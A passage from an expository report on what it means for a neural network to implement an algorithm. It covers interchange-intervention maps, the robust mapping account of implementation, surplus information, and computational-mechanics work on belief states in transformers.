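The contrived maps are worthless by this measure, since a proof that used one would have to go through all the stored answers. But the method is hard to extend to large models because real weights deviate from any tidy description. A proof has to allow for the worst combination of these small deviations, so the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be interesting. A compact proof also may not show which account of the mechanism is right, because it certifies the model's accuracy, and two different accounts might both yield short proofs of that.

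### Requiring the match to hold on new inputs

A map that has memorised answers should fail on inputs it was not trained on. In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues tested maps on new sentences, but the names in them could also have appeared in training. In a further test on the largest Pythia model, they used entirely different names for training and testing. The RevNet map no longer worked for the model with random weights but still worked perfectly for the trained model, where a rotation also did reasonably well.

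This is the clearest difference in their results between a model that has learned the task and one that has not. It comes from one model and one layer, but it fits what we would expect from the proof. A map can use a trained model's general method for handling unfamiliar names, but a random model has no such method, so the map must learn what to do with each name.

It is hard to decide how new the inputs must be. Ordinary held-out data are not enough, because random networks scored above 80% on Premack's task with inputs that the maps had not seen in training, and the RevNets that matched both algorithms for P, Q and R passed the same kind of test. Those inputs came from the same random source as the training data, whereas changing the names made the inputs differ more from that data.

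If the inputs are too different, however, the test may be unfair. A network might use the school method for two-digit numbers and something else for longer ones. A map's failure on five-digit numbers would then not count against the claim about two-digit ones. Some philosophers may also find it odd that whether a network is carrying a 1 now depends on how it would treat inputs it may never receive. Defenders of the test can answer that new inputs are evidence about the mechanism but not part of what makes the claim true.

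### Accepting the theorem

Geiger and colleagues accept that, if maps are unrestricted, every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task. They understand causal explanation in terms of control, and by that standard they find nothing wrong with the contrived maps, because anyone who had such a map could set each of the algorithm's variables separately and get exactly the predicted result. They suggest reading the proof as a method for controlling a network.

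Geiger and colleagues argue that a claim matching a network to an algorithm can be true and still explain little. People rarely want to understand a network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs. They have seen a small sample of what it does and want to know how it will handle other cases, how it will change with further training, and what it will do on tasks that lack an exact definition. An algorithm helps with this only if the network processes new inputs by the same steps. The map between them therefore has to use variables that are "native to how the system works", and Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on the map to differ between brains and artificial networks, and between tasks.

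This position keeps the definition of implementation simple, but it makes claims about implementation much less informative. "This network implements the school method" would mean little more than that the network adds correctly and is big enough. When researchers say they have found an algorithm in a model, they surely mean more than that. The interesting part of their claim would be that the algorithm explains the model's behaviour, and whether it does would depend partly on what someone wants to predict. The appeal to control is also debatable. In the addition example, setting the carry to 0 produces 85 because the map matches that setting to activations that produce 85. An engineer with a list of the activations that produce each desired output would have the same control without any algorithm.

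Méloux and colleagues consider a similar view, that several explanations can be acceptable as long as each is useful for prediction or control. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motions in different terms. The comparison is only partly apt, because those two formulations predict the same result for every experiment, whereas a network that stores sums in a table and one that carries digits would probably behave differently on longer numbers or after some of their neurons were damaged.

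### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

In March 2026, Sun and Toneva proposed an easier question in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, which is whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. If many algorithms fit one circuit and many circuits fit one algorithm, we learn little from comparing a single circuit with a single algorithm. They therefore compare families of implementations, and count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

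Nobody can list all the implementations, so they sample some. They take a model and alter components that earlier work found to be irrelevant to the task, which gives variants that should still use the same algorithm. They measure how similar two variants are by how well a linear map turns the activations of one into those of the other. Each round compares two variants of the first model with a variant of the second, and then does the reverse. Let s be the number of comparisons, over n rounds, in which the variants of the same model are at least as close to each other as to the outsider. The score, called congruity, is

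1 − |s/n − 1|

If the two models use the same algorithm, a model's own variant should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If its own variant is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. Each transformer decided whether a list of ten numbers contained every number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six by hand, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and generated 100 variants of each. Congruity was high between variants of the same program. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so the score reflected degrees of similarity.

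They then studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Other researchers had already studied the circuits and concluded that the two families solve the task differently. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, though a few pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one. For instance, Pythia's 160-million-weight model seems to do this task the same way as its 2.8-billion-weight model.

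The theorem still applies to this method. Sun and Toneva, citing Sutter and colleagues, note that allowing every alignment makes the set of implementations so large that comparing sets is uninformative. They also prove that similar activations guarantee similar interpretations only up to an error that grows with the variety of circuits each interpretation covers. Their results thus depend on restricting the alignments and on measuring similarity with linear maps. To make the variants, they also need to know which components are irrelevant, and in the XOR network each of 85 circuits would have implied a different set of irrelevant components.

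## Implementation as a match in information: the robust mapping account

In the contrived map for 36+59, the coordinate that stood for a carried 1 also identified both numbers in the sum, even though a carried 1 on paper does not determine them (28+14 produces the same carry). Anderson and Piccinini's robust mapping account, a theory of implementation, forbids such surplus information. They defend it in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation* and develop it in the 2024 book that the remarks introduce.

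Neal Anderson studies the physics of information, and Gualtiero Piccinini is a philosopher. The theory has a practical motive in Anderson's field. In transistors a few nanometres wide, noise and quantum effects can blur the difference between a 1 and a 0. According to a post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, physicists who study the limits of such devices have to define which processes still count as digital computation.

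### Neither more nor less

In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, a physical system implements a computation only if

1. every value of every variable in the computational description has physical states, belonging to some part of the system, that map to it,
2. whenever physical states p₁ and p₂ map to computational states s₁ and s₂, the physical step from p₁ to p₂ maps to the computational step from s₁ to s₂, and
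3. every physical state that maps to a computational state s is exactly as informative about the course of the computation as s is.

Anderson and Piccinini call the third condition physical-computational equivalence and treat it as the centre of their account. The book states it in the language of physical information theory. A simpler version in ordinary probabilities is that, for every physical state p that maps to s and every possible run r of the computation,

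Pr(r | p) = Pr(r | s)

Learning the exact physical state should not change anyone's expectations about the run if they already know the computational state.

A physical state could carry less information about the computation than its computational state does if the mapping changed over time. Suppose a high voltage counted as 1 on even ticks of a clock and as 0 on odd ticks. Someone who knew the voltage but not the tick would not know the bit. When the mapping stays fixed, anyone who knows p and the mapping also knows s, so the match can fail only if p carries surplus information.

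The warming rock's physical state carries more information about the supposed computation than its computational state does. The rock supposedly computes 0101, with temperatures T and T+2 both standing for 0. Someone who knows only that the state is 0 cannot tell whether this is the first 0 or the second, but someone who measures the temperature can. In a logic gate, by contrast, 0.97 volts and 1.02 volts may both count as 1. The next gate responds to them in the same way, and the difference comes from noise unrelated to the calculation, so the exact voltage adds no information about the computation.

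The condition also excludes objects that meet the earlier requirements. An object with a clock and a dial fails because its clock shows how many steps have passed. An object that records its inputs fails because its record shows all of them, even if the automaton it supposedly implements no longer stores them. Kersten (2026), in a review titled *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, reports that the book rejects a construction modelled on Chalmers's because it violates the condition on information, though it satisfies those on states and steps.

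Equal information alone is not enough for implementation. If the same rock is said to count 0, 1, 2, 3, each temperature stands for a different number, so the temperatures and the numbers are equally informative. The conditions on states and steps have to exclude this mapping. Kersten explains that the book requires the system's lawful dynamics to generate the steps of the computation, but a rock at T+2 may warm or cool depending on the sun.

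*Descriptive Strength and the Adequacy of Implementation Claims* calls a computational description weak if it meets only the conditions on states and steps, robust if it also meets the condition on information, and strong if an agent could also use the system to compute. Implementation requires only a robust description, so a computer too large for anyone to operate would still compute. Usability requires the system to do all the computing itself, with none left to the equipment that encodes its inputs or reads its outputs. A probe that reads 36 and 59 from a network and adds them itself would violate this requirement.

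### Whether the past counts

"The course of the computation" could mean only the steps still to come, or it could include those already taken. The Stanford Encyclopedia and Kersten both use the term "trajectory", but neither specifies whether it includes earlier states. There are good reasons to think it does.

One problem is that a rock that alternated between A and B indefinitely, as in Putnam's proof, would pass a test that counted only information about future states. In an automaton without inputs, the rules and the present state fix every later state, so no physical detail could add information about the future. The test can exclude this rock only if it counts information about how far the run has progressed. The four-step example is less decisive, because there the temperature also indicates how many steps remain.

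The condition's origin also supports this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the condition generalises a "faithfulness" requirement that James Ladyman and colleagues proposed in 2007. Their paper, *The connection between logical and thermodynamic irreversibility*, defends Landauer's principle, which links erasing information to producing heat. They define an L-machine as a physical system that implements a logical transformation L, and argue that if L is logically irreversible, every L-machine is thermodynamically irreversible.

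An AND gate shows why the past matters to that argument. Its output is 0 for three pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 does not determine the input. But if the gate settled at a slightly different voltage for each of the three pairs, someone could in principle work out the input from the voltage. The gate would have erased nothing, and there would be no reason to expect heat. The argument therefore needs a physical output that carries no more information about the input than the logical output does.

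The strict reading, which covers earlier states, thus has the better support. But it is much harder for a neural network to satisfy.

### The chip and a pair of neurons

What follows is this report's own application of Anderson and Piccinini's condition, first to the chips that run a language model and then to the network.

The chip passes when the computation consists of operations on bits. The exact charge in a memory cell adds no information beyond the bit it stores, apart from small traces that good circuits suppress. Other cells may hold earlier results or a count of the steps, but these are not surplus because the description of the chip has separate variables for them.

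A small difficulty arises when the bit patterns stand for numbers. Standard formats have two patterns for zero, one with each sign bit. Multiplying 0.75 by 0 gives positive zero, and multiplying −0.75 by 0 gives negative zero. Both stand for the number 0, but the sign bit carries information about an earlier step. On the strict reading, the chip robustly manipulates bit patterns but doesn't quite robustly multiply numbers. Nobody would conclude from this that chips can't multiply, so a usable version of the condition has to tolerate some leaked information.

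The network for Premack's task leaks more. Its first two neurons, h₁ and h₂, compare the first pair of inputs, x₁ and x₂. With binary inputs, they give these values:

| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | Computational state |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | same |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | same |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | different |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | different |

Activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both map to "different". The later units use only the sum h₁ + h₂, so they treat the two cases alike, and the layer would satisfy a condition that concerned only later states. But the activations also contain information, missing from "different", about which unequal pair was the input. Because the inputs are earlier states of the computation, the layer fails on the strict reading.

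If the four inputs are equally likely, "same" or "different" provides one bit of information about the input, while the activations provide 1.5 bits on average, a surplus of half a bit. The network's final output has no surplus, because it is 0 for every input whose correct answer is yes and 0.01 for every input whose correct answer is no. Under the strict condition, the network therefore computes the right answer but not the intermediate comparisons, even though interchange interventions on those comparisons worked exactly as predicted. Geiger and colleagues count the network as making the comparisons, because their definition allows an abstraction to merge (1, 0) and (0, 1) into one value.

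Under the strict condition, the network does implement a finer computation, with the values "first larger", "second larger" and "equal", but this doesn't show that it also implements the coarser one. In the discussion of their book, Anderson and Piccinini allow that a system can implement both a computation and another embedded in it, provided that each satisfies the information condition separately.

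Redescribing the neurons looks more promising. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 for both unequal pairs and 0 for equal ones, so it carries no surplus information. If the sum counts as a physical state in its own right, the network passes the test. But the same redescription then works for the rock. Whether its temperature is an even or odd number of degrees above T is also a physical quantity, and it carries information only about whether the supposed gate is at 0 or 1.

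To block this, we have to start from the detailed physical states and ask which of them the mapping may group together. Anderson and Piccinini describe their condition as a test for grouping "microphysical states", and both the pair of neurons and the rock fail that test. One might make an exception for weighted sums because the next layer reads them, but this is the restriction to linear maps again, and the information condition doesn't justify it.

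The condition is more helpful against the maps in the theorem about matching any network to any algorithm. If all pairs of numbers below 100 are equally likely to be added, the carry from the units column provides about one bit of information about the pair, while the contrived coordinate provides all 13.3 bits. This surplus of about 12 bits is a much better reason for suspicion than the half-bit in the small network. Interventions do not reveal it, since the contrived map passes every intervention test.

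Interpretability researchers could turn this into a check. After finding coordinates for a variable, they would collect inputs on which the variable has the same value and train a probe to tell those inputs apart using only the coordinates. If the probe succeeds, the coordinates hold more information than the variable, and they may represent only what is needed to compute it. The probe should succeed in the experiment on "dog" and "mammal", where the coordinates for entailment split into a representation of each word. Surplus information would not prove that the variable is absent, and the amount of surplus depends on how often each input occurs.

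### One feature among many

A transformer's residual stream carries far more information than any one step of an algorithm needs. If different texts always produce different vectors, as the theorem assumes, the whole vector identifies the whole text, so no simple algorithm could pass the strict test if its states corresponded to whole vectors.

The account doesn't require that, because a variable may correspond to a part of the system. The rest of the stream can hold other information, just as a chip has memory for other programs. But the stream has no obvious parts. A feature is usually a direction across all the stream's numbers, so features share those numbers. When two directions overlap, each feature affects the reading for the other. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.1, a feature with a strength of 10 adds 1 to the other's reading.

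Suppose the features for Texas that led Claude 3.5 Haiku from Dallas to Austin had a combined strength of 7 when the prompt mentioned Dallas and 6 when it mentioned Houston. These numbers are invented, but such a difference would be unsurprising. The city could be inferred from the strength but not from the computational state "Texas", so under the strict condition the features would not implement that state. If the difference also made Austin slightly more likely for one city than for the other, the features would fail even a test that covered only what happens next.

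The structure of a transformer makes it prone to leak information about its input. A logic gate removes most traces of how its output arose, but whatever a transformer layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Training penalises the model for wrong predictions, so it doesn't penalise traces of the input that don't worsen its predictions.

Without tolerance, the strict condition would therefore rule out most claims that a language model carries out a simple algorithm, which seems too severe. Someone who wrote the carried 1 in red whenever a sum contained a 6 would still be carrying a 1, although a reader could learn something about the sum from the ink. One can reply that colour is a separate property and only the digit's shape represents the carry, but a researcher can say the same about a direction in the residual stream. This again raises the question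 of which properties may count as separate.

### Brains and mechanisms

Brains raise a similar problem, which was discussed in a 2024 Brains Blog symposium on the book, with commentaries by André Curtis-Trudel, Marcin Miłkowski, Danielle Williams and Mazviita Chirimuuta. Chirimuuta argued that a brain has no clean division between the physical properties that matter to its signals and those that don't. In her analogy, one could send messages with a flock of sheep by confining them to paths with electric fences, so that only their positions on the paths mattered, or by letting them roam and gradually working out a code that uses their natural movements. Digital engineers take the first approach, which takes energy, whereas brains evolved under pressure to save energy.

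Anderson and Piccinini answered that every implementation depends on its material, but that the computation it implements need not. They added that their account makes no assumption about how neatly the relevant properties separate from the rest. This answers the point about materials, but their own condition still faces a difficulty. If physical differences between brain states in the same group change what the brain does next, those states are not equally informative, and the grouping fails.

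Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) continued the dispute. The book cites similarities between biological and artificial neural networks as evidence that brains compute in a way that does not depend on their material. Chirimuuta replies that a model without physical detail doesn't show that the brain implements a formal system. Chirimuuta's test is whether a description detailed enough to account for the brain's behaviour could feasibly run in a fundamentally different material, and Chirimuuta argues that the resources required make this unlikely.

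These considerations apply differently to a language model's chips and to the network running on them. The chips have the fences, so their bits are easy cases for the robust mapping account. Training built no fences between the variables of whatever algorithms the network uses, so in this respect its activations resemble the roaming sheep.

Williams had a different worry about brains. The book applies the robust mapping account to artefacts, but its chapter on the mind turns to Piccinini's older mechanistic account, on which computing systems are mechanisms with the function of computing. If each account explains what it takes to compute, the book seems to offer two theories instead of the promised unified one. Miłkowski, who has defended mechanistic accounts, wondered why the book still needed one. Kersten asks in the 2026 review whether the new account has made the old one obsolete.

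Anderson and Piccinini replied that the accounts are complementary. In their view, the robust mapping account determines whether a system bears the signature of a computation, whether or not the system has the function of performing it, and a mechanism can fulfil that function only if it bears the signature. They also described the requirement of distinct physical states for each value of each variable as a mechanistic constraint. Their reply answers the charge of inconsistency, and a function supplies a standard by which a faulty adder makes mistakes. But the reply doesn't show that brains meet the information condition. They say that finding the physical signature of computation in neural systems will take empirical work.

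Kersten also notes that the book says little about how cognitive scientists and neuroscientists use computational models. This gap would also matter to interpretability researchers, because their claims are nearly always approximate and they need to know how much surplus information there can be before a claim fails.

### Whether there has to be a line

Anderson and Piccinini (2017) held in *Pancomputationalism and the Computational Description of Physical Systems* that modest versions of the view that everything computes amount to little more than recognising causal similarities between physical processes and very primitive computing. The 2024 book goes further and rejects the claim that every physical system performs at least one computation.

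Curtis-Trudel doubts that anyone needs a general line between systems that compute and systems that don't. The same pile is 52 cards or one deck, depending on what we count. Stranger concepts would give other numbers, but this doesn't make counting trivial, because people ask how many cards or decks there are. Likewise, Curtis-Trudel suggests, many computational descriptions may be true of one system, and scientists can choose those that serve their purposes. Physical-computational equivalence would then be one useful standard among several.

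Anderson and Piccinini replied that counting depends on dividing a thing into real parts, whereas Putnam's groupings capture nothing about a system's structure or dynamics. They accept that a system can have several good computational descriptions, and they see no conflict between distinguishing systems that compute from those that don't and studying how scientists use the idea of computation.

For language models, the comparison with counting matters more than the line itself. Once someone asks how many cards are in the pile, 40 is a wrong answer, even though the pile can be divided in many other ways. A claim that a network carries a 1 can be wrong in the same way only if the researcher first specifies which differences between activations can be ignored in the mapping.

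## Computation as information kept about the past: computational mechanics

Anyone who maps activations to a carried 1 has to decide which differences between activations to ignore. In computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues began to develop in the late 1980s, the general rule is to ignore any difference in a system's past that does not affect its future. In this approach, a process computes by storing information about its past and using it to generate what comes next. The statistics of its behaviour determine how much information it has to store.

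### Causal states

Suppose a process produces a sequence of tokens. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

Pr(future | past) = Pr(future | past′), for futures of every length

The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them as tokens arrive make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon machine), the smallest machine that predicts the future as well as the whole past allows. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that, despite their name, causal states show what would happen under interventions only if the observer sees the whole system. Otherwise they are just the best available predictors.

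Under this rule, the activation patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the small network for Premack's task count as one state because what follows them is the same. The two patterns were distinct under Anderson and Piccinini's strict condition.

Once someone has decided what to measure, they have no mapping left to choose. If a rock warms steadily and we attach a list of chess positions to its temperatures, the smallest machine that produces that fixed list is a counter that steps through it. On this account, the rock counts but does not play chess. Almost anything with a memory computes something, so the account is a limited form of pancomputationalism.

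A predictor usually can't see the state of the source. In a hidden Markov model, the source moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each step. A simple example is the Zero-One-Random process, which emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Its hidden states are S₀ (about to emit the 0), S₁ (about to emit the 1) and S_R (about to emit the random bit). An observer who joins midway gives each state a probability of 1/3 and updates this belief state by Bayes' rule. After a token x,

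new belief in j = Σ_i (old belief in i) · Pr(emit x and move to j | i) / Pr(x)

Suppose the observer sees a 1. S₁ always emits a 1 and S_R does so half the time, so these two states have weights of 1/3 and 1/6. Dividing by their total gives 2/3 and 1/3. A source that was in S₁ is now in S_R, and one that was in S_R is now in S₀, so the new belief is 2/3 for S_R and 1/3 for S₀.

The next token is a 0. S₀ always emits a 0 and S_R emits one half the time, which gives each a weight of 1/3. The source is therefore equally likely to be in S₁ or S₀ now. If the third token is a 1, it can only have come from S₁, so the observer knows that the source is now in S_R.

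| Tokens seen | S₀ | S₁ | S_R | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Three of these beliefs give the same odds for the next token but different odds for the token after that. A predictor that merged them would predict the next token just as well but the following one less accurately.

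### A fractal in a small transformer

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a network trained only to predict the next token tracks such beliefs. Its main source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. At each step, the source stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075. Since any state can produce any token, an observer never becomes certain of the hidden state.

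A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each possible token updates the beliefs in a way that shrinks the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next token shrinks the copies again. The beliefs an ideal observer can reach therefore form a fractal, and the observer needs infinitely many states to predict the source, although the source has only three.

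The transformer had four layers with one attention head each, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context of ten tokens. Shai and colleagues ran it on every possible sequence, computed the ideal belief b for each, and used least squares to fit a linear map from the final activations a:

b ≈ Wa + c

The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. A map fitted to 20% of the activations gave much the same picture on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the best linear map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle. This shows that a linear map could not produce the fractal from unrelated activations.

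The result for Mess3 is less surprising than the picture suggests. One can calculate the belief from the next-token probabilities, so any network that predicts this source well must encode the belief in some form just before its output, and the only open question was whether that form was linear.

The Random-Random-XOR process, which emits two random bits and then their XOR, is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer contained these beliefs in linear form, but a map from the activations of all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered points agreed well with distances between the ideal beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and much less well with differences in next-token predictions (0.31).

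Shai and colleagues explain that the last layer only has to predict the next token, so the network can drop other distinctions by then. However, no component reads all the layers at one position together. Each attention head at a later position reads only from its own layer. The vector that combines the layers may therefore be the analyst's construction and not a variable of the network. A map from this vector also has several times as many inputs, which gives it more freedom to fit.

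Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, avoided part of this problem by using a mixture of two Mess3 sources. Each sequence comes from one of the two sources, so the predictor has to track which source is active as well as that source's state. The predictor's beliefs about both vary in five dimensions and the next-token probabilities in only two, yet a linear map from the residual stream recovered the beliefs with an R² of about 0.985. An untrained network scored about 0.45, because even random layers preserve a lot of information about recent tokens.

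### How attention builds the beliefs

Bayes' rule takes the tokens in order and computes each belief from the one before. Attention looks at all the earlier tokens at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what one attention layer can do instead. It can start from the long-run average π and add a separate correction for each token s:

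belief ≈ π + Σ_s [Pr(present state | token s) − π]

For Mess3, each correction is multiplied by 1 − 3x with each later token, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. If x = 0.15 and a token matches its state with probability 0.6, then after A and then B the sum gives the three states probabilities of 35%, 53% and 13%, while Bayes' rule gives 32%, 51% and 17%. The sum is close, but it ignores how each token's effect depends on the others.

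One-layer transformers trained on Mess3 used the sum. Their attention weights were multiplied by about 1 − 3x for each token further back, almost regardless of which tokens occurred. The vectors that attention added pointed towards the corners of a triangle, with one corner for each token. The feed-forward part then transformed this approximation into the fractal of full beliefs.

The theory also predicted that a model with one head would fail when x is above 1/3, because the corrections then alternate in sign and attention weights can't be negative. A trained model with one head did learn an incomplete picture. A model with two heads learned the full one, using one head for tokens at even distances and the other for tokens at odd distances. This is stronger evidence about procedure than a linear fit, because Piotrowski and colleagues derived the attention pattern from the source and the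 architecture and then found it in the trained network. The match was looser for some settings of the source, and they did not explain how the feed-forward part does the bending. They also extended the analysis to models with more layers, where later layers refine the beliefs.

Networks take another shortcut when several sources run at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token encoded one output from each of five sources. A joint belief about all five varies in 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only ten in total. The trained transformers used about ten, with a separate subspace for each source. When the researchers made the sources slightly dependent, so that separate beliefs lost information, the networks still learned the separate beliefs first and added dimensions only gradually.

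So even with synthetic data, the source did not fully determine what a network tracked. The finding is still encouraging for language models, because an exact joint belief about natural text would need far more dimensions than any residual stream has.

Which machine is smallest also depends on which kinds are allowed. Simplex, the research organisation where Shai and Riechers work, reports experiments on data that an ordinary hidden Markov model could generate only with infinitely many states. Quantum-like models could generate the same data with a few dimensions, and the networks represented the belief states of those smaller models.

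### From invented sources to language models

Jerpelea (2026) used text closer to natural language in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. Google's Gemma-2-2B wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations along one of eight directions, chosen by a hidden variable that moved between neighbouring states on a ring. A linear map from the activations of a 110-million-weight transformer trained on this text recovered the ideal beliefs about the variable with an R² of 0.49. A control model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other state, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only about 0.08 can reflect knowledge of the ring.

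The average activations for the eight states gave clearer evidence of the ring. Jerpelea compared all 2,520 ways of arranging the states in a circle, and the true order fitted best. In the control models, the true order fitted no better than a typical one.

Language models trained on ordinary text can also form beliefs about a source whose output appears in the prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-1.7B long sequences from hidden Markov models. A linear map recovered the ideal beliefs from the model's activations, and when the researchers replaced the relevant activations in later layers with those from another sequence, the prediction changed accordingly. For one kind of source, the map also fitted well in the first few layers, but replacing the entire vector there did not change the prediction as expected, presumably because later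 layers could gather the evidence again from the earlier tokens, which the researchers had not altered. In a weaker model, OLMo-2-1B, the beliefs were easy to decode, but no replacement changed the prediction as expected. That model also predicted poorly, so its outputs were not following the beliefs even before any replacement.

Dai and colleagues then compared candidate algorithms. One predicts from the last few tokens, with weights fitted to the prompt, and another updates a belief recursively. The internal quantities of the first had more influence on Qwen's predictions. The researchers conclude that language models approximate ideal prediction with a limited window rather than updating optimally at each token. The evidence comes from linear probes and sources with small alphabets, so the conclusion may not hold for richer text.

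A single linear map can also be unsuitable when activations lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B with numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same average and spread. The activations for different averages lay along a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 made the predictions at around 500 much too spread out. Moving them along the curve kept the spread closer to the right value.

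Nobody can compute an ideal observer's beliefs about ordinary text, so belief states found there can't be checked against the correct ones. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. In five of the 13 candidate groups, the mixture of features predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Only one of the five, which seems to track grammatical person, also did well at steering the model's text, scoring 0.419 against 0.358 for a group of randomly chosen features. Levinson calls this evidence preliminary, which seems right. Belief states in language models are much better supported for artificial sequences in a prompt than for the text the models were trained on.

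### Holding a belief and using it

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, directly measured how far the information that can be decoded from a network can differ from the information it uses. They trained transformers on hidden Markov sources, then trained them further to choose actions for which part of the belief was irrelevant. After the networks had learned from a demonstrator's choices, the portion of this irrelevant information that affects next-token prediction was still 98% as decodable as before. Yet the networks' choices responded to the irrelevant part of the belief only 15% as strongly as the original model's did. The networks still used it to predict tokens, so whether a network uses a belief depends on the task. Li and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Balcells and colleagues in which open language models used beliefs they had formed from a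 prompt.

A belief can affect the output without being used to compute the next belief. In an ε-machine, the present state and the next token determine the next state. In a one-layer transformer, however, attention reads the token vectors before the feed-forward part has produced any full belief, so the belief at one position can't influence the belief at the next. If a researcher overwrote the belief at one position while the network was reading a given text, the prediction at that position would change, but later predictions would not.

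Such a network passes through the right states, but none of them causes the next one. By Chalmers's definition it does not implement the ε-machine, and "a sum of corrections followed by a bend" describes it better. A recurrent network, which carries one state from token to token, could implement the machine. Keenan Pepper found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks in 2024, so we can't tell from the fractal which procedure produced it.

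Shai and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they had not tested whether their networks contain a circuit for Bayesian updating. They also mentioned a hand-built transformer that predicts the Random-Random-XOR process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

The gap matters for addition too. The sums 36+59 and 41+54 both come to 95, but only the first involves a carry. If the text that follows depends only on the answer, the two prompts belong to the same causal state. A description derived from the data therefore contains no carried 1, so it can't help decide whether a network uses one.

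### A level that predicts itself

Computational mechanics can also describe the machine itself instead of the data it predicts. Rosas and colleagues do this to define when a system runs software. Let X be a detailed process, such as the charges in a chip, and let Z be a coarser one computed from it, such as the bits. Z is informationally closed if

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

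where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing tells us about another. In a closed level, the charges are no help in predicting later bits once we know the earlier bits.

Rosas and colleagues compare the smallest machine that predicts Z from Z's own past with the smallest machine that predicts Z from the past of X. They call Z causally closed if the states of the two machines correspond one to one. They prove that this is equivalent to informational closure, and they regard any level that meets this condition as software. For example, when a program executes c = a + b, the value of c depends on the values of a and b but not on how the transistors store them.

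They also define computational closure, which holds when merging states of the ε-machine for X gives the ε-machine for Z. Informational closure implies computational closure when Z depends only on the present state of X, but the reverse does not hold. The review *Emergence* (2025) restates these ideas in plainer terms and finds it unclear how they relate to novelty, another proposed mark of emergence.

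The bits in a chip come very close to closure, and so do the network's stored activations if the description fixes the order of the additions. We can test a further level of digits and carries for closure by measuring whether the full activations predict later digits and carries better than earlier digits and carries do. In a trained network they probably would, slightly, because traces of the input stay in the residual stream. This account, like the robust mapping account, therefore needs a tolerance for small departures from closure before it can apply to an algorithm in a language model.

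Some trivial levels are also closed, such as pure noise, which nothing at either level helps to predict. Rosas and colleagues therefore also examine the ε-machine, which for noise has a single state and so performs no meaningful computation.

A one-layer transformer reading a given text is a harder case. Suppose its beliefs are ideal, so that each one contains everything the earlier tokens reveal about the later ones. No other activation can then improve a forecast of later beliefs, so the sequence of beliefs is informationally closed and, by the theorem, causally closed. Yet overwriting one belief does not change any later ones. Rosas and colleagues' caveat about interventions covers this case, because their causal reading requires the observed probabilities to stay the same under intervention, and here they change.

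## Whether computing requires a function, a meaning or an observer

An ε-machine or a causal model describes what a process does, but not whether it does it correctly. If a network continues "36+59=" with 94, one can describe its states and causes just as well as if it had answered 95. Yet people say that it got the sum wrong, which implies that it should have answered differently. Many philosophers conclude that computing requires more than the right pattern of states. Some think the system must have the function of computing, some that its states must mean something, and some that somebody must be using it.

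### Mechanisms that have the function of computing

Piccinini's older theory, the mechanistic account, holds that computing requires a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a computing system, on this account, as a mechanism whose organised parts each have a function and whose overall function is to process vehicles according to a rule. A vehicle is the physical state, or set of states, that the computation operates on, such as a string of voltages. The rule depends on differences between parts of the vehicle, such as a high voltage in one position and a low one in the next.

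The vehicles must also be medium-flexible, meaning that the rule concerns only certain ways a vehicle can vary, and that quite different materials can vary in those ways. For example, adding binary digits requires something with two distinguishable states, which voltages, marbles and magnetised spots all provide.

These conditions exclude most physical systems. A hurricane doesn't qualify because none of its parts has a function. A stomach has a function, but digestion needs particular chemicals, so a device that moved voltages around in the same pattern would not digest anything.

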